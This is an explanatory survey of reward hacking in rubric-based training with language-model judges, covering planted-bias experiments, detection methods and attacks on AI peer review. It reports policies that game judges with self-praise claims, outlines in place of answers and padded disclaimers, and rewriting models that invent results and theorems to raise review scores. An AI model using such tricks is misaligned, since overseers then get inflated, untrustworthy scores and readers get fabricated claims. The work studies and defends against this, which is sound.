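GPT-5.4 wrote a one-sentence explanation of each of the 53,447 wrong credits, and a smaller model sorted the explanations by kind of error. Three kinds each made up about a third of the total.

In *partial compound* errors (36.0%), the judge gives credit for a criterion with several requirements when the reply meets only some of them. If the shop's rubric includes "states the 30-day limit and tells the customer to bring her receipt", a reply that states only the limit gets the credit. Every judge had been explicitly instructed to withhold credit unless the reply met all parts of a criterion.

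*Implicit-as-explicit* errors (34.6%) occur when the judge fills in something the answer never states and gives credit for it. For example, the criterion might be "explains that the 30 days run from the date of purchase", and a reply that says only "you have 30 days" gets the credit. In other cases, the judge credits a recommendation that lacks the required reason.

*Imprecise verification* (29.4%) covers answers that are on topic but don't contain the required claim. For example, a reply that mentions a special returns deadline for electronics might pass a criterion that requires the 30-day limit.

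The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the three kinds occurred in nearly the same proportions for both judges, in both subjects and throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that these are general weaknesses in checking answers against rubrics. An answer that mentions many likely topics without committing to specifics will earn credit through all three kinds of error, so the policy didn't need an unusual strategy to exploit them. Because GPT-5.4 was also on the panel, the sorting reflects that model's judgements about what went wrong.

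### When the judge is right and the rubric is incomplete

A perfect judge would still reward only what the rubric contains. Mahmoud and colleagues tested how much this mattered by comparing answers from the medical policy trained with the strong judge to those from the untrained model. The same three frontier models made the comparison twice, once with the rubrics and once without.

They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. On 70% of the questions where both methods produced a winner by majority vote, the trained model won with the rubric and lost without it.

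The judges without rubrics also scored each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated this on HealthBench questions, which the policy hadn't seen in training.

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Untrained, HealthBench | Trained, HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
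| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

This fits the theorem about omitted attributes. The policy improved on completeness, which the rubric measures well, and got worse on almost everything else. Training with the strong judge instead of the weak one roughly halved the decline in overall quality in medicine and cut it from 1.65 points to 0.31 in science.

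The content of the rubrics may explain this. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a formatting feature. Only 8.6% went to avoiding errors or other unwanted content. A rubric writer can list the facts an answer needs but not every way it might mislead. The reward is also a weighted sum, so gains on the many criteria about presence can offset losses on the few about errors.

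During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers increased most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. A disclaimer is easy to add to any medical answer. The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778.

The evidence for this connection is only correlational. When answers to the same question were compared over the course of training, those that met more presence criteria tended to be longer and to contain more factual claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues propose training a policy on a rebalanced rubric as a next step, which would test whether the imbalance causes the decline.

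The lower marks for factual correctness don't show that the model became worse at medicine. Longer answers had more errors mainly because they made more claims, and the share of claims that were wrong had almost no correlation with how many presence criteria an answer met ($r = -0.008$). The judges' scale also counted errors, giving 5 for one or two and 3 for three or four, so an answer three times as long would lose marks even if the policy was just as reliable per sentence. The lower mark isn't unfair, because a patient who reads three times as many claims will read more false ones.

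The second comparison was also only partly "rubric-free". Its judges had no criteria for the particular question, but their instructions listed general qualities, including conciseness. They were also told to score an answer that lists many items and gets several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one. That preference is sensible, but the rubrics rewarded the opposite. The 78.4% therefore partly measures the disagreement between the rubrics and the judges' instructions. No doctor took part in the comparison.

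By contrast, the human experts who read research plans preferred the trained model's, and they also judged the plans as a whole. Those plans had a 750-word limit, and the judge could refuse credit for an item if the part of the plan addressing it was vague or wasteful. The researchers also stopped training when a stronger model began to disagree. Any of these could explain the better outcome. The decline that Mahmoud and colleagues found can therefore probably be avoided, though their results suggest that a stronger judge alone won't be enough.

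### Planting a bias to see when a model finds it

In ordinary training, a judge has many biases at once and nobody knows exactly what they are. The experiments by Wang and colleagues, who planted known biases in judges, get around this with a simple reward:

$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{unbiased}} + \alpha\,b.$$

In this setup, which the researchers call CHERRL, $J_{\text{unbiased}}$ is an ordinary rubric score between 0 and 1. A second judge checks only for the planted feature and sets $b$ to 1 if the answer has it and 0 if not. The bonus $\alpha$ is 0.5 in the main runs. The researchers record both parts of the reward, so they can see whether the policy is gaining from the task or from the bonus.

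They trained Qwen3-4B on two tasks, general instruction-following (the VerInstruct dataset) and HealthBench. For each, they planted one of four preferences. *Lexical* bias rewarded certain words or phrases, such as "empower" in one task and closings like "feel free to ask" in the other. *Tone* bias rewarded blessings and reassuring endings. *Self-praise* bias rewarded claims that the answer met the user's needs. *Format* bias rewarded a rigid structure, such as exactly three sections.

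The *onset* of hacking is the first step at which the biased reward clearly exceeds the unbiased one and the planted feature is common among the top-scoring answers. The thresholds are a matter of choice, so Wang and colleagues tried twelve combinations and used the most frequent result.

| Task | Planted preference | Odds ratio before hacking | Onset (training step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Lexical | 1.09 | 116 |
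| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| VerInstruct | Tone | – | none |
| HealthBench | Tone | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Lexical | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| HealthBench | Format | – | none |

Some onsets are sharper than others. The twelve threshold combinations placed the onset of format bias anywhere from step 301 to step 443, but all placed the onset of lexical bias on HealthBench between steps 91 and 95.

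The odds ratio compares the odds that good and bad answers had the planted feature during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. If 5% of successful answers praised themselves and 9% of unsuccessful ones did, the odds ratio would be about 0.53. A value above 1 means the feature was more common in successful answers. Wang and colleagues argue that ordinary training then reinforces the feature along with whatever made the answers good, so the policy soon produces it often enough to collect the bonus. When the ratio is low, learning the task discourages the feature and delays the policy's discovery of the bonus.

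That explanation fits the six main onsets well, but it fits the follow-up runs with other bonus sizes less well. With $\alpha$ at 0.3, lexical bias on HealthBench had a lower odds ratio than format bias on VerInstruct (0.79 against 0.88), so the policy should have found the lexical bias later. Instead, it found the lexical bias at step 133 and the format bias at step 316. The order was also reversed with $\alpha$ at 1.0. These runs don't cleanly refute the explanation, because the two tasks differ in other ways. The odds ratio plausibly influences when the policy finds a bias, but six runs and a partial exception don't yet show that it is a reliable predictor.

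How often a feature appears must also matter, because GRPO can reward a closing phrase only if some answer in the group includes it. If a phrase occurs in 1% of answers, a group of 16 has about a 15% chance of containing it. If it occurs in one answer in 10,000, the chance falls to 0.16%. Wang and colleagues suspect that this is why the policy never found tone bias in instruction-following or format bias in medical answers, since both features are rare there. They think longer training might eventually have uncovered them.

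Once the policy had found a bias, it usually exploited it quickly. In five of the six hacked runs, the share of answers with the feature rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps. Format bias was the exception. To find out why, the researchers asked the untrained model to produce each feature. It succeeded 100% of the time with the lexical feature, 98.7% with tone and 95% with self-praise, but only 66% with format. How quickly a policy can learn to produce a feature apparently limits how quickly it can exploit a preference for that feature.

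The policy found the bias earlier when the bonus was larger. On HealthBench, it found the lexical bias at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, at step 91 with 0.5 and at step 70 with 1.0. But the size of the bonus had little effect on how quickly the biased behaviour spread afterwards. With format bias, the share of answers with the required structure took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30% at every bonus size. GRPO's division by the standard deviation may contribute, because it removes some of the difference between large and small bonuses.

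These bonuses are large compared with the likely biases of a real judge. With a bonus of 0.5, a mediocre answer with the right phrase scores as much as a perfect answer without it. A real judge's preferences are also likely to vary in degree and be mixed together, so CHERRL is better suited to showing how a policy finds a bias than to estimating how often this happens in practice. Its "unbiased" judge is also a language model, though in a check of 24 training steps its scores differed from the researchers' scores by only 0.095 on average.

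Short trials can miss self-praise because it appears late. A developer who stopped after 400 steps would have seen no sign of trouble in either task, yet self-praise was the most damaging of the planted biases. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8. Training without a planted bias raised the score to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. The policies that learned lexical or tone tricks scored 44.4 and 43.2, still slightly above the untrained model.

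In instruction-following, the self-praising policy dropped from 31.7 to 23.7 on IFBench, which tests whether models follow precise instructions. But on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares general answers, it scored 10.5, compared with 10.3 for the untrained model and 8.5 for the policy trained without a planted bias. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Arena-Hard judge also gives higher scores to the same habits. Someone choosing between the trained policies by Arena-Hard score would have picked the one that was worst at following instructions.

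## How can one tell whether a rising score reflects better work?

A developer who watches only the training judge's score may see steady progress throughout a hacked run. The simplest check is to have a second judge score the same answers. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this while training Qwen3-8B on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, Qwen3-8B answered 1,000 difficult HealthBench questions not used in training. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model from another company, then graded the answers against the same rubrics.

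Both models' scores for the policy rose at first. Claude's peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 percentage points. In a similar run on science questions, Claude's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

### Why a constant bias can't separate the curves

Let $Q(t)$ be the true quality of the policy's answers at step $t$. The training judge reports $Q(t) + b_1(t)$ and the reference judge reports $Q(t) + b_2(t)$, where $b_1$ and $b_2$ are their average biases. Subtracting one from the other removes the true quality:

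$$\text{gap}(t) = b_1(t) - b_2(t).$$

If neither bias changes, the gap stays the same however much the policy improves or gets worse. Yang and colleagues therefore don't interpret the size of the gap, because GPT-4o-mini might always score answers 29 points higher than Claude does. But with that constant difference, its scores would still fall if the answers got worse.

A growing gap is weaker evidence of hacking when both scores are rising, because a judge's bias often depends on how many criteria an answer meets. Suppose the training judge makes no mistakes, and the reference judge wrongly rejects 30% of the criteria that an answer meets. If quality $Q$, the share of criteria met, doubles from 0.3 to 0.6, the reference score rises from 0.21 to 0.42, and the gap doubles from 0.09 to 0.18 without any hacking. A judge that wrongly credits a share $f$ of unmet criteria and wrongly rejects a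 share $m$ of met ones gives a score of $f + (1-f-m)\,Q$. As long as $f + m$ is below 1 and the error rates stay fixed, this score rises and falls with quality. So if one judge's score rises while the other's falls, the error rates of at least one judge must have changed.

The curves can't show which judge that is. Claude might have graded more harshly as the answers grew longer or more formulaic. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, so they also examined which criteria only GPT-4o-mini credited and how the answers had changed. Both checks pointed to template-like shortcuts. An error that both judges share is harder to notice. If both reward a definite deadline and neither checks the returns rule, both scores rise while the shop's customers get wrong answers.

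### How far can one trust the reference judge?

The three frontier models on Mahmoud and colleagues' panel agreed with science experts about as well as with medical experts. In both subjects, their agreement was similar to that between human graders in earlier studies. The models' unanimous rejections also matched the experts' rejections about equally well in the two subjects. But the graded answers came from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, not from policies trained to satisfy a rubric judge, so this check mainly shows that the panel can grade ordinary answers.

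A panel also provides less independent evidence than its size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. For each of the 1,000 pairs, the majority answer of 100 people served as the correct one. Kohli then estimated how many independent judges the panel was worth:

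$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}.$$

Here $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this number above 2.6. By this formula, a panel of three would be equivalent to about 1.7.

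When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same ability would have been right more than 99.9%. The panel's majority vote was only 0.2 points more accurate than the best single judge, and on two other datasets the best judge beat the panel. Some of these errors are debatable, because Kohli deliberately included pairs on which people disagreed. But the panel was also worth about two independent judges on a preference task.

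*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a somewhat better figure, with ten open-weight judges equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. Using different model families, prompt styles or training seeds didn't eliminate the shared errors. Ignoring these errors can make a small improvement look conclusive. In repeated samples of 100 pairs of answers, a test that counted every vote as independent found a significant preference 79% of the time, compared with 52% for a test that counted each pair once.

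Better judges also cost more. Yang and colleagues paid 20 times as much per token for Claude as for GPT-4o-mini, so they could afford to use it for periodic checks but not for every training answer.

### Comparing the policy with and without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that takes less compute and doesn't need a judge. Their *self-internalisation gap* measures how close training has brought the policy to writing the same answers without the rubric as it can already write with it.

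At each checkpoint, they put the rubric in the policy's instructions and sample ten answers to each of 300 questions. The policy then processes each answer again without the rubric. Both times, the researchers record the log-probability of each token, which is the logarithm of the probability the policy gives to that token, and average it over the answer. The gap is

$$\Delta = \text{average of }\big(\ell_{\text{without rubric}} - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}\big),$$

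where $\ell$ is an answer's average log-probability per token. $\Delta$ is normally negative, because the policy wrote the answers with the rubric in view. If it gives each token a probability of 0.50 with the rubric and 0.40 without it, $\Delta$ is about −0.22. If training raises the second figure to 0.45, $\Delta$ becomes −0.11. A value near zero means that the policy would write much the same answers without the rubric.

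The rubric might prompt the shop's chatbot to state the 30-day limit and mention the receipt. If training makes such replies more likely without the rubric, the gap shrinks. If the chatbot instead learns to fool the judge with a vague mention of "our returns deadline", the gap should stop shrinking or start to grow.

Within each of the four main runs, $\Delta$ and the panel's score had a correlation between 0.91 and 0.97, but both rose early in training and then slowed, and any two such curves will correlate strongly. The timing of the peaks is better evidence. With the weak judge, $\Delta$ peaked in mid-training, within 100 steps of the panel's score, while the training judge's score peaked at or near the end.

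The signal also worked for larger policies trained with the weak judge on medical questions. $\Delta$ peaked at the same checkpoint as the panel's score for the 7- and 14-billion-parameter policies, and 75 steps earlier for the 32-billion one. Stopping at $\Delta$'s peak gave a panel score at most 0.13% below the best checkpoint's. Stopping at the training judge's peak gave a score between 0.45% and 1.81% below it, so stopping on time helped only modestly in these runs.

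$\Delta$ could also shrink because the answers written with the rubric got worse. Mahmoud and colleagues checked this by having the panel grade those answers throughout the weak-judge runs. The answers' scores stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 in medicine and between 0.65 and 0.69 in science. Longer answers don't explain the results either, because answers lengthened most in the weak-judge runs, where $\Delta$ stopped shrinking.

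But $\Delta$ might miss a trick that the policy learns to use whether or not it can see the rubric. It also doesn't measure anything the rubric omits. In the strong-judge medical run, $\Delta$ kept improving to the end, although judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers. Computing $\Delta$ also requires access to the policy's token probabilities, which an outside auditor may not have.

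### Finding the onset in training logs

Another approach is to look directly for the trick that raises the score. Xuekang Wang and colleagues, who built the CHERRL experiments with planted biases, also built an agent called RHDA to detect when hacking began. They gave it the questions, answers, rubrics and overall scores from each training step, but not the unbiased score, the bonus or any description of the planted bias.

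The agent, a language model with tools for reading samples and running Python code, first compares answers from early and late in training. If it notices a suspicious habit, such as a stock closing phrase, it counts how often the habit appears at several steps in between. It then examines the steps where the count rises most and reports when the habit set in, with supporting examples. If no suspicion holds up, it can finish without raising an alert.

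The researchers compared RHDA with Claude Code, a general coding agent, running both on Qwen3.5-plus. They also tested a simple monitor that used the same model to read three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps, with no memory between steps. The ranges in the table come from the twelve ways of defining the onset.

| Planted preference | Reference onset (range) | RHDA | Claude Code | Simple monitor |
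|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 490 | 332 |
| VerInstruct, lexical | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 220 | 169 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 341 | 283 |
| HealthBench, lexical | 91 (91–95) | 86 | 96 | none |
| HealthBench, tone | 68 (68–79) | 75 | 91 | none |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | 474 | none |

RHDA's estimates fell within the range in four runs and were five or six steps early in the other two. On average, its estimates were 20 steps from the reference onset, compared with 33 for Claude Code's. The simple monitor missed all three medical runs, even when given the scores. A doctor's answer that ends with "feel free to ask" looks harmless on its own. It becomes suspicious only when hardly any early answers end that way and most of the later high-scoring ones do. Each RHDA run cost about 5 cents.

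The agent was better at finding when the hacking started than at explaining it. On the medical lexical run, it cited the "feel free" phrases as evidence but labelled the problem as excessive length. When it was allowed too few tool calls, it often reported the onset only near the end of training, when the hacking was obvious. In an exploratory run with a different model, the agent mainly compared the first and last checkpoints and reported an onset at step 631 instead of 116. Wang and colleagues warn that the agent can report high confidence even when an alert is mistaken in this way.

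All six test runs contained hacking, so these results don't show how often RHDA would raise a false alarm on a run without hacking. The agent also searched complete logs after training, which is easier than spotting a new behavior during training. Each run had a single planted bias that left a visible pattern in the text. An invented returns exception, worded differently each time, would be much harder to count.

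### Making the judge quote its evidence

Once developers recognise a trick, they can grade the same answers again with instructions that rule it out. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used this method to compare two ways of preparing a student model for rubric-based training, both of which gave a larger teacher model the rubric. In supervised fine-tuning, the student learned to reproduce the teacher's complete answers. In on-policy distillation, the student wrote its own answers and learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token. Both students then trained on science questions with Qwen3-32B as the judge.

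After 600 steps of rubric-based training, the student that started with fine-tuning scored 0.830, and the one that started with distillation scored 0.894. The first had learned to claim that its answers were good. Asked to derive a formula in statistical physics, it asserted that it had presented the derivation, that the answer had at least 7,000 words, and that "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge gave this answer full marks and gave 0.648 to the other student's answer, which wrote out formulas.

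The researchers searched for such claims by keyword and flagged 75.2% of the first student's answers and 1.7% of the second's. They then had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, with new instructions to give no credit for claims of correctness alone and to quote supporting text for each content criterion it marked as met. A further check removed credit if the quotation wasn't in the answer or was only a heading or a request for an answer. The first student's average fell to 0.404, while the second's barely changed, at 0.889.

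Nearly all of the drop came from the new instructions. They lowered the first student's average to 0.422, and checking the quotations lowered it by only another 0.018. Since the judge was the same model, it could evidently recognise empty claims but hadn't been told to disregard them. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of that instruction from that of requiring a quotation.

The exact size of the drop to 0.404 may not carry over to other runs. In a separate comparison on held-out questions, GPT-4o-mini applied similar rules to every answer, and the 7-billion-parameter student scored 0.815 and 0.829 under the two methods. These scores don't contradict the drop, because the judge and questions were different.

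When Xinpeng Wang and colleagues stopped telling the teacher to maximise its score, the fine-tuned student developed a different trick during the later training and began to write outlines instead of answers. Its response on why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting included the instruction "provide a quantitative example", and the judge gave it 30 points out of 30. A search for lists of such instructions flagged 42.6% of the student's responses, and regrading lowered its average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

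The original keyword search could have missed many of these outlines, since they don't have to claim anything about their own quality, and answers it doesn't flag keep their old scores. A search can also flag legitimate answers, such as step-by-step advice, so the judge has to grade flagged answers again. Even then, a quotation proves only that the answer contains the text. For example, "You have 60 days to return your headphones" meets the criterion "gives a definite deadline" whether or not the deadline is correct.

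### Do judges stay reliable on optimised outputs?

All these methods except the self-internalisation gap rely on a language model to read text that optimisation may have changed. A judge that agrees with people on ordinary text may do much worse on such text. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested this with judges that decide whether a model's output is harmful, using outputs from attempts to get past models' safeguards. Some of these attempts used a judge's score to guide the search.

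The study used 6,642 human labels. On a balanced sample, the judges' accuracy was often close to the 50% expected from guessing. Neither human ratings of harm nor the judges' scores rose consistently over successive attempts. Averaging several judges' scores didn't produce a clear link with the human ratings, and for some kinds of request, nearly all the judges agreed but were usually wrong.

The figures exaggerate how often such judges fail overall, because people labelled only outputs that another automated judge had already marked as harmful. This left out most of the easy refusals. But an optimiser also keeps outputs that a judge has approved, so the study is better evidence about the outputs that optimisation selects than about typical ones.

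One remedy is to have people review a sample of the judge's positive verdicts and correct the total. If a judge marks 80 of 100 attempts as successes, and people confirm half of those they review, the better estimate is 40. Developers could do the same with rubric credits. They would need a fresh sample later in training, because the share of credits that people confirm may fall as the policy learns.

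### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What it needs | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference judge with the same rubric | A stronger judge and new questions | Credit that only the training judge gives | Errors that both judges make, and anything the rubric omits |
| Self-internalisation gap | The rubric and the policy's token probabilities | The point where training stops bringing the policy closer to its rubric-guided answers | Omissions from the rubric, and tricks used with or without it |
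| Agent that reads logs | Answers and scores from throughout training | New habits in high-scoring answers | Tricks that leave no repeated pattern |
| Regrading with quotations | A known trick to rule out | Claims and outlines without the required content | Unknown tricks, and false statements that the judge can quote |
| Human review of a sample | Qualified readers and time | Errors that language models share | Rare faults, and errors the readers can't recognise |

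The automated methods can help reviewers choose which answers to read. If the self-internalisation gap stops shrinking at step 250, a reviewer can compare answers from steps 200, 250 and 300 instead of sampling the whole run. If an agent reports a new closing phrase, the reviewer can check whether the rest of the answer has also changed. The reviewer should judge some answers without the rubric too, because the first two methods in the table measure success by the rubric's criteria.

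For the shop, she would need the returns rule and the customer's question. With those, she could see when a reply invents an exception, even if two judges have approved it and every criterion has a supporting quotation.

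## What can outsiders do with criteria they can read?

An outsider can use a criterion without training anything. Suppose the shop's rubric rewards replies that cite the returns rule. The firm that supplies the chatbot can open every reply with "Under section 4 of our returns policy" and then give any deadline it likes. Roy and colleagues measured how often such answers fool a judge.

Their test uses three language models from different companies. The attacker reads one criterion, then writes a question and an answer that should score well on that criterion while violating its intent. The judge scores the answer from 0 to 10. The verifier labels each high-scoring answer as an exploit or a genuine success, without knowing the attacker's strategy or the judge's score. A criterion's *verified fool rate* is the share of all attacks that earn a high score and that the verifier labels as exploits:

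$$\mathrm{VFR}(r) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[J(p_i,x_i;r)\ge\tau\big]\,V(p_i,x_i,r).$$

$J(p_i,x_i;r)$ is the judge's score for answer $x_i$ to question $p_i$ under criterion $r$. The term before $V$ is 1 if that score reaches the threshold $\tau$ and 0 otherwise, and $V$ is 1 if the verifier finds an exploit. Roy and colleagues set $\tau$ to 7 and $N$ to 500 for every criterion. If 300 of the 500 answers score 7 or more, and the verifier labels 180 of those as exploits, the rate is 0.36. The other 120 don't count, because an attacker trying to cheat may write a good answer anyway. When three people read 25 high-scoring attacks, the majority considered 6 genuine.

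### Judges can agree and still be easy to fool

The audit covered rubrics from six methods. Five derive their criteria from records of which answers people preferred, while AgentEval starts from a description of the task. Three judges also scored ordinary answers under each rubric. The table gives their agreement as Krippendorff's $\alpha$, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance.

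| Source of the rubric | Average number of criteria | Agreement among judges ($\alpha$) | Verified fool rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-Rubric | 20.0 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| AgentEval | 4.0 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| CritiQ | 5.8 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| PReMISE | 20.0 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| AutoRule | 26.2 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Inverse CAI | 2.8 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

Even the most resistant rubrics let through about three attacks in ten, and agreement among judges is a poor guide to how resistant a rubric is. On one collection of human preferences, the AgentEval and Inverse CAI rubrics produced almost identical agreement (0.81), but their fool rates were 0.30 and 0.69. The judges reached that agreement on ordinary answers, where a citation usually comes with a correct claim. If all three judges accept a citation as sufficient, they will agree on fraudulent answers as well as ordinary ones.

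Auto-Rubric's low rate is less impressive than it looks. On the dataset where Roy and colleagues checked this, each of its twenty criteria applied to only 3% of questions on average, so a typical question had fewer than one relevant criterion. Criteria that rarely apply give an attacker little to exploit, but they also give the judge little help.

Their own rubrics had a fool rate of 0.46, which they attribute to specific wording. One criterion requires every claim to rest on reported evidence or an established mechanism, which an attacker can imitate with citations and technical vocabulary. A vague criterion such as "helpfulness" gives the attacker less to imitate. They therefore edit the criteria to close loopholes instead of making them vaguer. The table only partly supports their explanation, because their analysis describes the criteria from both AgentEval and Inverse CAI as generic,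 yet those two methods are near opposite ends of the table.

The verifier also makes mistakes. On 42 high-scoring answers, some from attacks and some ordinary, it flagged 22 as exploits. The human majority agreed with 16 of those and found 3 that it had missed, for a total of 19, so the true rates may be somewhat lower than those in the table. According to one appendix, the verifier also wasn't told which criterion was targeted. If so, it was judging whether an answer looked like gaming in general, which isn't quite what the formula requires.

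A real outsider could succeed more or less often than these rates suggest, depending on their position. At a rate of 0.30, someone with five independent attempts would succeed at least once 83% of the time. A stronger attacker might do better still, which is why Roy and colleagues call the rate a lower bound. But their attacker chose the question as well as the answer, which a chatbot firm can't do. It also had to satisfy only one criterion at a time, and an answer that exploits one criterion may lose marks on others.

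### What difference does knowing the rules make?

An attacker with a published rubric can look for gaps before submitting anything, while one without it has to learn from verdicts, each of which may cost money or attract attention. The attacker in the audit had the exact wording of the criterion but no feedback on its attempts. The chatbot firm, by contrast, might see a score for every reply but have no access to the rubric.

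An outsider can use the published criteria to build a practice judge by giving them to a language model and asking it to grade a draft. The practice judge may differ from the real one, but both are told to look for the same things. The outsider can revise the draft using as many critiques as they can pay for, and the owner of the real judge sees only the finished submission.

Scientific peer review is a good place to study this because conferences publish their reviewer guidelines and authors have a lot to gain from a better score. AI reviews are also already in use. A commercial detector labelled 21% of the 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026 as fully AI-generated, and AAAI 2026, another large AI conference, officially supplied AI reviews alongside human ones.

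### Rewriting a paper to answer its review

In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (ICML 2026), Baumann, Pei and colleagues tested what an author could gain from an AI review. They picked 60 ICLR 2026 papers at random and had a language model review each one, giving a summary, strengths, weaknesses, questions and a rating from 1 to 10. They then gave a model each paper with its review and asked it to rewrite the paper for a higher score. The AI reviewer rated the new version.

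The researchers call this *paper laundering*. It takes a single rewrite, needs no hidden instructions to the reviewer, and costs about $0.25 per paper. They tested four sets of instructions, two rewriting models (GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4) and three reviewing models (the same two and Claude Sonnet 4.5), for a total of 24 conditions. Ratings rose by 0.45 points on average, and the increase was statistically significant in nearly every condition.

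A gain of 0.45 is modest for a single paper. The labels on the rating scale are two points apart, with 4 just below the acceptance threshold and 6 just above it. If a conference averaged one AI review with three unchanged human reviews, the average would rise by only 0.11. That could still matter for a borderline paper, and trying takes so little that an author has little reason not to.

The experiment can't show how much of the 0.45 gain came from the critique. All four sets of instructions in the appendix include the original score and the full review, so the gain combines the effect of the critique with that of a capable editor who has been asked to raise the score. The same editor might have achieved much of it from the paper alone.

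An author who has read a few AI reviews might be able to guess some of the comments and prepare for them before getting a review. Baumann and colleagues found the phrase "how does the method handle" in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrases in human reviews at ICLR appeared in fewer than 1%.

Researchers could isolate the effect of the critique by giving the same model the paper alone, the paper with its score, or the paper with its full review. In a fourth condition, they could substitute the review of a different paper, much as Lee and colleagues shuffled comments between molecules. This control would show whether the model benefits from the particular comments or just from seeing what reviewers tend to write.

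Some of the changes to the papers also went beyond style. The researchers inspected five papers whose ratings had risen by at least one point. Most edits restructured introductions or made abstracts more confident, but one rewritten paper had a new section with invented accuracy figures for different settings of the method, and another had a new theorem with no proof in the original.

The rewriting model is instructed to resolve every weakness raised in a review, including the criticism that the experiments are too thin. It can't run an experiment, so it can comply only by discussing the existing results at greater length or inventing new ones. An honest author with a computer would respond to the same comment by running the experiment.

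### Keeping the evidence fixed

We can't tell how much of the gain in Baumann and colleagues' results came from invented material. Two studies from June 2026 reduced that problem by restricting what the attacker could change.

In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) divided each paper into three zones. The attacker could rewrite the abstract, introduction, related work, discussion and conclusion, as long as it added no unsupported scientific claims. It could rephrase the methods description and results analysis but had to preserve their factual content. It couldn't change data, tables, figures, equations, proofs or numerical results.

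The attack runs for up to eight rounds. In each round, a language model reads several AI reviews of the current best version of the paper and lists recurring opinions. It then picks from more than twenty ways to change the paper's presentation, such as describing its relation to earlier work differently. After the edit, the AI reviewer writes a new set of reviews, and a separate model compares them with the original ones. The attacker keeps the new version only if the reviews are more favourable overall and a combined score beats the previous best.

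The researchers tested the attack on more than 500 unpublished preprints in machine learning, computer vision and language processing. They gave the AI reviewers (Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-mini) the official guidelines of major conferences, so an author with a practice judge could do something close to this attack. Scores rose by an average of 1.21 points out of 10, and 75.1% of papers gained at least one point.

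As in the translation loop, part of such a gain can be luck, because only higher-scoring versions are kept. If the average score of each version had a random error of 0.3 points and the edits did nothing, the best of eight versions would still appear about 0.4 points better. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain an average gain of 1.21 unless the reviews are much noisier than this. Scoring the final version with fresh reviews would remove the effect.

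Yang and colleagues found that changing how a paper presents its contribution worked much better than local polishing, reformatting tables or adding algorithm boxes. Highlighting the paper's strengths reliably raised the reviewer's opinion of it, but trying to argue away its weaknesses often backfired. The praise in a review may therefore be more useful to an outsider than the complaints, because it shows what the reviewer already values, and the author can give those points more prominence without fixing anything.

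Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, restricted the attacker much further. It could change only the abstract, about 3.5% of the paper's text, and it learned from scores without using the written reviews. Their main results cover 80 rejected papers, half from ICLR 2025 and half from a conference for AI-generated research. Another 20 papers came from *Nature Communications*.

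Their method runs for five rounds. In most settings, a model writes four new abstracts per round, and the AI reviewer rates the paper six times with each one. The abstract with the highest average rating becomes the starting point for the next round if it beats the current one. One version of the attack preserves the abstract's meaning, another writes a new abstract from a summary of the paper, and a third exaggerates the paper's contribution. Each version takes an author about five minutes and costs about $1.

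The researchers counted an attack as successful if the average of eight reviews rose and the rise was statistically significant at the 5% level. Taking the best of the three versions, they succeeded on about 38% of papers. Chance alone would produce at most about 15%, since each version has a 5% chance of a false success. They also report that ratings rose for more than 60% of papers, but this is weaker evidence because random variation would raise the average for many papers, especially with three attempts at each.

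Successful attacks raised the rating by an average of 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and 0.88 with GPT-5.4 Mini. If the papers where the attack failed gained nothing, the averages over all papers would be roughly 0.5 and 0.3, which would make the attack closer in strength to paper laundering than to the eight-round attack.

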